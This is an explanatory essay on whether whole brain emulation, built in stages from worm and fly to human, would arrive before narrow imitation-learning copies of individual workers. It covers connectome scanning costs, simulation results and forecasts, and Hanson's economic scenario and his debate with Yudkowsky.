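# Whole brain emulation built in stages, or narrow imitations of individual workers first?

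## Two ways to copy a worker

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a person by scanning their brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan and running the model on a computer. The model should behave as the original brain would. An imitation system is software that learns from records of what a person did and then does the same in a limited setting, without a model of the person's brain. Either could in principle put a skilled worker's abilities on a computer, where a company could run as many copies as it could pay for. Both engineering and economics affect which arrives first and whether good imitations would leave anyone a reason to pay for an emulation.

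An experienced insurance claims handler decides whether an insurer must pay a claim and, if so, how much. In *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) says the work includes checking that the policy covers the loss, ruling out fraud, contacting a claimant's doctor or employer when a claim looks doubtful, talking to lawyers, negotiating a settlement and authorising the payment. Beginners handle small claims under an experienced colleague and move on to larger ones as they learn. The Bureau counted 389,700 jobs in this group of occupations in 2025, with median pay of $78,020 a year, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Suppose one handler's employer has kept every file she worked on for ten years and wants to copy her. It could start from her brain or from the files.

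### Copying the brain

The standard account of the first route is *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report by the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom. They borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, and the economist Robin Hanson explains the term in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants an old program on a new computer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same things. Or they can, without understanding the program, write an emulator that makes the new computer respond to it as the old computer would. Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation.

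With present methods, scanning begins after death. Technicians would fix the handler's brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice. The images have to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom consulted thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The scan must also show how the tissue functions, which is harder than showing its shape. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that electron microscopes capture very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is. As a partial solution, it proposes recording the activity of neurons in the living brain before it is cut. Cutting destroys the brain, so the insurer could not keep the original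 handler as well as the copy.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software first has to correct distortions and fill gaps, then follow each neuron from slice to slice and find its synapses. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. The connectome can't compute anything by itself, so the next step is to identify each cell's type and estimate its properties, such as how readily it fires. The model also needs equations for how the parts behave, including the rules by which neurons and synapses change over minutes to months, which is how a brain learns. Without these rules, a copy of the handler might settle a claim the way she did on the day of the scan, but it could not get used to a new policy wording.

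With whole brain emulation, nobody would have to find out how the handler recognises a staged accident. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that accurate knowledge of the brain's small parts and their local interactions is enough to reproduce the skill. Researchers would still need some theory to know which data matter and how to test the result, but they would mostly need to understand cells rather than insurance work.

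Simulation means running the finished model. This requires memory to hold the state of every part, processors to update that state, and fast links between the processors, because the parts of a brain constantly affect one another. It also requires a body, simulated or robotic, and surroundings for the body to act in. For a claims handler, the surroundings could be as simple as a desk, a screen and a telephone.

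Sandberg and Bostrom set out several levels of success for an emulation, two of which are relevant to the handler. An "individual brain emulation" would behave more like her brain than like any other, and would keep most of her memories and skills. A "social role-fit emulation" could perform all the tasks of some normally human job. The employer wants the job done, and it is not obvious how closely a model must match her brain to do it. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say that the relation between these levels is unclear. A partial emulation models only part of a brain, or a whole brain at too low a fidelity to do what the original does. Nobody has yet completed a whole brain emulation, even of an insect. After the release of a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reminded excited readers that "we have not uploaded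 flies".

### Copying the decisions

The second route starts from records of a worker's past work. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more experts. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In the simplest case, the expert supplies pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where each s is a situation the expert faced and each a is the action the expert took. The learning system has to approximate the policy that produced the pairs.

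A claims handler's work over ten years provides a long list of situations, each paired with the action she took. The situation is the claim file as it stood when she acted, including the policy terms, photographs of the damage, witness statements and letters so far. The action is what she did next, such as paying $4,200, asking for another repair estimate or sending the case to the fraud investigators. The most direct way to copy her is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the action from the situation. When a new file arrives, the model predicts what she would have done, and the insurer's software does it.

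These methods generally aim to reproduce the expert's behaviour, not to find better strategies, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress. If the handler has always been too generous about water damage, a faithful imitation will be too. Some methods try to correct for an imperfect expert. Another family, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal that the expert's choices seem to serve and then trains a system to pursue it. This may carry over better to changed conditions, but it still relies on observing her behaviour and does not copy any part of her brain.

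The files also usually omit how confident the worker was in each decision. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast imitation learning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. The larger model can output a probability for every option, and the smaller one learns from those probabilities. A human expert normally records only the choice. If the handler refused a claim in March, the file looks the same whether she was certain or nearly paid it.

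A digital twin is an imitation system with a somewhat different purpose, which is to answer or choose as one named individual would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of how well language models mimic individual survey respondents, calls every such twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. It proposes judging a twin by its usefulness, meaning that the twin should be close enough to the person to give realistic answers, including ones that reflect the person's gaps in knowledge. A twin of the claims handler might answer questions about her opinions on flood insurance without ever settling a claim.

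### Causes and behaviour

Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between the two routes formally. A system has an internal state x that changes in response to inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X, rule F and way of producing outputs. It *simulates* the first if the same inputs, from a matching starting state, lead to the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if F is also the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are paired.

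For the claims handler, f is the working of her brain and O includes what she writes in the file. An emulation has to get f right. Training an imitation system constrains only its outputs, and only for the kinds of input in the records, so any F that fits the recorded inputs and outputs is acceptable.

The strict definition is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain such dynamics. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise level. An emulated handler could then decide a borderline claim differently from the original and still count as a success, if the original might also have decided it that way.

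Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show why getting the causes right matters. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They explain that a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine how the writer's brain works, so many different inner workings could have produced the same pages.

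Claims files have the same weakness. Suppose a town floods for the first time and the handler's insurer receives hundreds of claims of a kind she has never seen. A good emulation would draw on everything she would have used, including things she learned outside work and her way of talking to people whose homes have just been damaged. The imitation system has only the patterns in her old files, which may or may not be enough to handle the new claims. Such events are rare, though. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without reproducing the feathers and muscles of birds. An insurer might likewise be content with correct decisions on ordinary claims, however the system reaches them.

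### General AI, which copies nobody

The insurer could also use general AI instead of copying anyone. General AI is a model that is trained on the output of very many people and can do many kinds of work, like the large language models behind today's chatbots. Its training data might include insurance manuals, court rulings and repair price lists, but nothing written by the handler.

General systems are usually judged by how well they do the work, not by how closely they resemble a particular worker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as artificial general intelligence if, in many different fields, it does most of the work that people are paid for at least as well as they do. A general model can fall short of that and still settle claims. If it avoids overpaying for water damage where the handler would have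 overpaid, it has done the work better than she would have but imitated her less closely.

The headline "AI replaces claims handler" might describe either of two results, which have different consequences for emulation. If a system trained on the handler's files makes the same decisions she does, including her mistakes, then imitation of individuals works. If a general model that never had the files settles claims equally well, then the job can be done without copying anyone.

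In practice the two methods overlap, because an easy way to make a digital twin is to give a general model one person's records and tell it to answer as that person. *Synthetic Personalities* distinguishes twins built on one person's history from models trained further on the responses of many people. One of the latter, Centaur, can predict the behaviour of participants it was not trained on. A sensible test of the handler's twin is to remove her files and measure how much worse it gets at predicting her decisions. If it hardly gets worse, its accuracy comes mostly from the general model.

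### Hanson's scenario

Hanson put the idea of copying workers in economic terms. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the possibility that designing intelligence from scratch is extremely hard. Computers might then match the brain's raw power long before anyone could program them to match its abilities. If brain science had by then produced good models of small brain units, people could move a mind to a computer without understanding it. Hanson calls the result an upload.

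Hanson assumes that when the first upload runs, machines may beat people at many particular tasks but have not made human labour unimportant in general. He then imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, and the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. It would need no upbringing or law school. If even a few uploads reason this way and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies until pay for contract lawyers falls close to the lowest wage any of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one woman. Hanson expects total wealth to rise while wages fall, for ordinary people as well as for uploads.

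The same story could be told about the claims handler. Multiplying the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job count for that modest group of occupations by the median wage gives roughly $30 billion a year in the United States. Hanson thought investors would pay for the first uploads because of sums like that.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends the scenario to book length, using "em" as short for a brain emulation. A firm trains one em for a job and copies it a million times. Ems arrive within perhaps a century and displace humans in most jobs, and the economy may double in size every few weeks. The order of events is the same as in the 1994 version. Extrapolating from past progress, Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems appear, so em labour will be in high demand for a substantial period.

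### Four questions

Whether anyone will ever copy the claims handler by scanning her brain depends on four things, and they can come out differently.

1. Do researchers have to build an emulation in stages? They might need to succeed with a worm, a fly and a mouse before a human brain, or with pieces of a brain before the whole. A large enough project might also be able to skip some of this.

2. Do the stages pay? Sandberg and Bostrom expect partial emulations to be useful in themselves. Hanson's 1994 article has a bleaker picture of the not-quite-good-enough human brain model, most of which he thinks would go mad or attempt suicide. If the stages are necessary and earn nothing, somebody has to fund all of them for the sake of the last.

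3. Do narrow imitations come first? The answer may vary with the job and with how exact a copy the buyer wants. General AI could also get there before any imitation of a particular person does.

4. Do imitations make a full emulation unnecessary? Arriving first is not enough for that. An imitation system might take over the handler's routine files and leave the flood claims to her, in which case an emulation of her would still have something to sell. Or general AI might take the flood claims too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on AI safety strategy, is about a neighbouring problem: when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and whether it would matter by then.

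## The stages by which a brain emulation would be built

Scanning, translation and simulation have to happen in that order, because nobody can model a synapse that the scan missed. A team has more choice about which animals to practise on and how much of the biology to include. Researchers have tried versions of all three steps on worms, fish and flies, and some of the steps on small pieces of mouse and human brain.

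### Scanning

To follow the thinnest branches of a neuron through tissue, software needs images with a resolution of about 10 nanometres in each direction, according to Schons. At that resolution, images of a one-millimetre worm take up 4 to 12 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. AI-based compression can reduce these sizes by a factor of up to 128.

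Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the existing maps that show synapses. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe two ways of using them. In the first, a machine cuts the tissue into slices and collects them on a tape, and the microscope then images them one after another. In the second, the microscope images the top of a block of tissue, a machine removes that layer, and the microscope images the layer underneath. Both methods produce greyscale images.

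Expansion microscopy avoids both the need for an electron microscope and the grey images it produces. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells the tissue to up to twenty times its original size. An ordinary light microscope can then show synapses, and fluorescent dyes can mark particular proteins, including the receptors that help determine how a neuron responds.

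All these methods need a dead brain, and no present method can scan a brain in enough detail without destroying it. Light scatters in living tissue, so a microscope can resolve single cells only to a depth of about a millimetre. MRI can image a whole living brain but is far too coarse to show synapses. A dead brain can also be imaged over years once it has been chemically fixed.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Mouse neurons are large and heavily branched, and checking the tracing of a single one currently costs about $1,000.

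### How much AI helps with tracing

Most of that $1,000 pays for human proofreaders. Software traces each neuron from image to image, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and the proofreaders have to find these mistakes. According to Schons, a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread and a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more.

The newest large map confirms the figure for flies. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. According to Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, Google's software did the tracing, and experts at Cambridge and Janelia checked and labelled the results.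 MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is roughly half an hour per neuron, even with AI doing the first pass.

For a mouse brain, proofreading would account for most of the cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping tools, estimates that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost.

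Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool trained on thousands of verified neurons. When the software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores whether the result is biologically plausible and rejects it if not. Schons says this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Applied to the Wellcome estimate, that would lower the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the imaging. E11 Bio is working on the same problem by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a colour, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell even across a gap.

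Schons now expects a first mouse connectome made with these tools to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody has yet used them on a whole mouse brain. AI has greatly reduced the largest cost, but it has helped less with cutting, staining and imaging, which happen in a laboratory and take weeks or years.

### From wiring to working neurons

A connectome leaves out much of what neurons do. Researchers tested this in the worm by switching on single neurons with light while recording from others, for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often travelled in ways the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Jain and Lichtman add that substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its structure in any way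 a standard microscope would detect.

Recordings of living neurons could supply some of the missing values, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best optical recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 20 times a second. Schons's target is to record all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second, which would produce about 700 times as much data. Both Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain this way in the foreseeable future.

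Their alternative is to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Researchers would first work out how structure relates to function in animals small enough to measure completely, then apply what they learned to scans of larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The approach is also the main technical reason for starting with small animals.

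A project might instead skip mapping the wiring and learn from recordings alone. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' next activity. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would imitate the activity without reproducing its causes, and a project emulating one particular person could not pool recordings from thousands of copies of that person.

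#### Fast signals and slow changes

A model of a neuron has to get two things right. The first is how the neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds and seconds. Physiologists have had good equations for this for decades and have checked them against recordings many times, although they still disagree about how much detail a model needs.

The other is the update rules, which are much less well understood. A synapse can become stronger or weaker over minutes to hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Researchers have rules that reproduce changes seen in the laboratory. For example, a synapse tends to strengthen if the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one. Researchers don't know whether such rules hold for the messier activity of a brain in everyday life. The changes also depend on which genes are active and which proteins a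 cell is making, and therefore on sleep, stress, hormones and drugs. Some sedatives, for instance, interfere with forming new memories but leave a person able to talk.

The measurements are also hard to make. To learn how synapses change, researchers would like to examine the same ones throughout a brain twice, a few days apart. But the microscopes that show every synapse destroy them in the process, so researchers can't examine them a second time.

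A project can skip the update rules if it only needs a frozen model, which responds to inputs but does not learn from them. Nearly all existing models of whole nervous systems are frozen. This may not matter for a simulated fly that only has to extend its mouthparts towards sugar. A frozen model of a person could perhaps behave plausibly for a few minutes. A model with slightly wrong update rules might learn and change in ways the original never would have.

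### Choosing a neuron model

Simulation begins with a choice of equations. The simplest common choice for a neuron that fires is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It treats the neuron as a single point with a voltage V, which follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's electrical resistance, V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to when left alone, and τ determines how quickly it returns. Input raises V, and the leak brings it back toward V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage drops back, and it sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to.

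Hodgkin–Huxley models go further and describe the channels in the cell's membrane that let charged particles through, each with its own equation for opening and closing. A modeller can also divide the neuron into compartments, so that different branches can have different voltages. Such models can reproduce more of what a real neuron does, but someone has to measure or guess every additional detail. Schons estimates that even a simple neuron with a few synapses takes hundreds of parameters to model, and that detailed ones often take millions.

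Computing power matters less at this step than one might expect. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but there is still no faithful model of a worm. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that they had simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But the researchers had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and given each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Researchers can therefore skip the earlier stages and run a simulation of human size, but it will not emulate any particular person's brain.

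### From worm to human

The table gives the position for the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, with figures from them and from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 in the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
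| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, partly proofread | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, barely proofread | Small samples in patients |

**The worm.** Researchers have had a worm connectome for forty years. The best-known attempt to simulate the worm from it, OpenWorm, began in 2011 and can make a simulated worm crawl, but signals in its main version run only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, runs them both ways. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in many small compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The simulated worm senses a chemical and approaches it in a realistic zigzag. When Zhao and colleagues removed the synapses or the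 neurons' branches, it moved forward less well.

The researchers checked five of BAAIWorm's neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells. For the whole network, they compared how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated in the model and in living worms, and found a mean squared error of 0.076. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so the typical error is about 0.28, which is not small. The researchers had adjusted the synapses to make the model's activity resemble that of living worms, so the figure measures how well the adjustment worked more than it tests a prediction. BAAIWorm does not learn, and it leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons.

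Larval zebrafish are transparent, which makes them the best vertebrates for recording neural activity. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to various tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In 2025 the team published the recordings as a benchmark, so that other groups can test how well their models predict activity that was not used to train them. Once the wiring diagram is finished, modellers can test whether knowing one fish's connections improves predictions of that fish's activity. Models exist of particular fish circuits, some with bodies, but no model of the whole animal comes close to reproducing its full behaviour.

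The fruit fly has provided the most informative test of what wiring alone can do. In a 2024 paper, Shiu and colleagues took a connectome of about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections and modelled every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. They used software predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger to decide whether its connections excite or inhibit. When they switched on the virtual sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that drive feeding, and the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced a grooming response. Unlike the BAAIWorm result, this success depended little on fitting the connections to the behaviour being tested. But the test covered only a few responses, with most of the virtual brain silent, and the model could not learn.

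In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body. The company's announcement, covered in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, described a complete brain emulation producing several behaviours. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, also said the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure is for the model without a body, so it doesn't measure the virtual fly's accuracy.

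The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the connectome model of the brain responds, and the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers picked these few from the more than a thousand in a fly and decided by hand how each should affect the body. Two control turning, for example, and another controls walking speed. The connectome model steers the fly, but separate controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk produce the leg movements. Eon called the activity in the visual neurons "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

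A group at the University of Washington quickly showed why the walking proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it walked, rewarding it for success. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia suspects that a random network attached in the same way might walk too. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and told The Transmitter that the Eon fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The objection is weaker against the feeding and grooming responses, which the brain model had already produced without a trained body.

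Comparing a brain model with a scrambled-wiring version of it is a good way to find out what the connectome contributes. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) describes a rough model of more than 20,000 fly neurons that was more stable, and fired in more varied patterns, than a version with random connections. The real wiring evidently matters, at least for the general character of the activity. To support a claim about behaviour, the comparison would need to show that a simulated fly with scrambled wiring fails to walk or eat properly.

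Better maps may also replace some of Eon's hand-made links. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a fly connectome, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces the nervous system's interactions with the rest of the body, which earlier maps had left out.

**The mouse.** There is no complete mouse connectome yet. The largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS. According to NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute, the programme's first eleven grants include projects to build electron microscopy pipelines for the whole mouse brain. The immediate targets are smaller. The Allen Institute's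 *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes plans to map 10 cubic millimetres, which is 2 or 3% of a mouse brain. Schons reports that the programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

The Allen Institute in Seattle reports a simulation of 230,000 neurons in a column of mouse visual cortex. A piece of cortex doesn't produce behaviour on its own, so modellers have to judge the simulation by its electrical activity.

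The largest human brain sample, about a cubic millimetre, is roughly one-millionth of a brain. People had fully proofread 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a much larger plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Although it is called a digital twin, the model would not copy a specific person's choices. The project has produced no results yet, and The Transmitter notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

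### Dates and costs

Schons thinks that a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, could be built within three to eight years for around $100 million. If that works, he suggests about $1 billion for a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human.

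The cost estimate also depends on equipment getting cheaper. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his main estimate for the whole emulation.

Other recent estimates look similar but come largely from the same people. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that an insect-sized emulation could be built within the decade for the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a mouse emulation would cost over $1 billion and a human one over $10 billion. The Allen Institute estimates three to eight years for the fly and the fish and "a few decades" for the human, but one of its investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-authored the report.

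An older forecast used a more formal method. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 possible futures, each with randomly chosen values for the main unknowns. In each future, emulation arrives when the slowest of three requirements is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Serious work on scanning could start any time in the following 30 years and would then take ten years, give or take ten. Neuroscience had a much wider spread. The date for hardware depended on how detailed the simulation had to be, on a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, and on how long computers kept getting cheaper. In a fifth of the futures, computers never became good enough. Among the rest, the median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040.

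Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Hardware came last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, but when he used older data on computer prices, neuroscience most often came last. Zanichelli and colleagues now regard biological data as the main obstacle. Which obstacle is last affects how much warning the world would get. If it is hardware, people will see emulated mice well before computers can handle a human brain. If it is a gap in neuroscience, someone may close it suddenly, when computers powerful enough for a human brain already exist.

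Faster AI could move all these dates forward. Schons expects very large gains at some steps but doubts that they will carry through a long chain of laboratory work in which each step waits for the one before. This seems right for the chemistry, since better software can't make a fixative soak into tissue much faster. It is less clearly right for the translation step, where Jain and Lichtman suggest that AI could learn to estimate synapse strengths and other missing values from the wiring. But the AI would need recordings and wiring from the same animals to learn this, and very few such datasets exist.

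### What a project could skip

Researchers do not have to finish one species before starting on the next. Models of the fly have overtaken the unfinished models of the worm in several ways. Schons explains that methods often don't transfer between animals. The worm has few neurons, but it twists so much as it crawls that software loses track of them. Many of its neurons also use graded signals instead of firing as a mammal's would, so success with the worm would be weak evidence about success with the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods for mammalian brains while work on small animals continues.

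A project can't skip testing on a smaller brain, because researchers can't thoroughly check a model of a human one. With a larval zebrafish, they can record activity across most of the brain, scan the same fish, build a model and see whether it predicts the recordings. If it fails, they can add a type of cell or a set of proteins to the model and try again with another fish. In a human brain, they could compare the model with only a tiny sample of neurons, and would find it hard to tell which missing detail had caused an error.

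Suppose a team scans the claims handler's brain and discovers a year later that its stains missed a protein that controls how her synapses change. The team may be able to image some of the slices again if they still exist, but it can no longer record her living brain, and it can't scan a second copy of her. A team that made the same mistake with a mouse could scan another mouse. For this reason alone, a responsible project would rehearse the complete procedure on animals, probably many times, before attempting it on a particular person.

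Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic rather than a copy of one person, with data pooled from many brains, as the first worm connectome was. To copy the handler, researchers would still have to show that they could capture what makes her brain different from other people's.

The research therefore has to proceed in stages, though not through a fixed list of species. But a necessary stage may be worth nothing to a customer. For example, drug companies have to run small safety trials before large ones, even though a small trial gives them nothing to sell.

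## What an unfinished emulation is worth

A brain model can match the original in most respects and still be unable to do a day's work. Suppose an emulation of the claims handler knows everything she knew about insurance and reads a file as she would, but loses track of the case after ten minutes because one type of synapse in the model recovers too slowly. The insurer could not use it to handle claims. If most errors in an emulation are like this one, the stages before the last will earn almost nothing as labour, even if scientists learn a lot from them.

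### The threshold argument

Hanson argued for this view in June 2011, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky thought, and Hanson disputed, that the first group to build a machine of greater than human intelligence would quickly control far more of its new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had of theirs.

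In the transcript, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson offers emulation as the case that best fits Yudkowsky's fears. He says a project has nothing until it has a working emulation, which then works as well as a person and can be copied many times. He compares this to a signal from aliens, which is only noise until someone finds the code and then yields one technological secret after another. Yudkowsky restates the idea as laboratories all over the world improving their emulation technology while the quality of the resulting emulation rises in a sharp step. Hanson agrees, and Yudkowsky compares it to dialling 90% of his phone number correctly, which "does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky".

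Hanson was less ready to accept the economic half of the argument. When Yudkowsky asked whether he put the probability of such a threshold above 50%, Hanson said it depended on which technology was ready last. If computers were already cheap when the first emulation worked, its owners could run many copies at once. He thought this relatively unlikely. If computers were still expensive, the emulation would start working just as suddenly but would give its owners little economic power. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, a page on a personal wiki, concludes that even Hanson expects one group to pull far ahead, but it quotes the exchange only as far as "Exactly" and leaves out the condition he adds next.

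A threshold of this kind is compatible with steady technical progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement, and describes large jumps as extremely rare across all technologies. But whether progress jumps depends on what one measures. The cost of mapping a neuron could fall steadily until the first emulation works, while the wages that emulations earn would stay at zero for decades and then leap. Nuclear fission behaves similarly, as If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to slightly more.

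Someone would have to pay for the decades in which an unfinished emulation is worth nothing. In a 2008 essay in the same volume, Hanson guesses that once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups will try. He expects most of them to fail within ten years, because few investors tolerate losses for longer. On this account, the stages don't pay for themselves, and investors fund them only for a small chance of an enormous return.

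### Picking the lock

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggested that emulation has a threshold, unlike most technologies, because emulators copy a finished technology instead of designing one. She imagined an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People might get a little better at picking locks every year but have no nanotechnology until the day they open the lock, when they get all of it. Similarly, evolution has already designed the brain, and a project that can copy the design accurately gets everything in it at once.

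Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that copying a brain and understanding it lie on a continuum. As neuroscientists learn more, they might reproduce some features of human thought, find principles that help other kinds of AI, or work out how to run an emulation on less hardware. Some of this work could produce better-than-human performance at particular tasks before any emulation was cheap enough to replace a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the same overlap is dangerous because partial emulations would give AI developers new capabilities.

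Christiano did not reject the threshold, though. He guessed that emulation was particularly likely to cause a big jump, but noted that the same reasoning makes emulation less likely, because people who learn a lot from the brain along the way may build some other AI first. The jump would be largest if scanning and computing became good enough while researchers still understood very little. His comment partly answers a question on Issawiki about whether "Paul", presumably Christiano, would apply his usual argument that people make a bad version of a thing before they make a good one.

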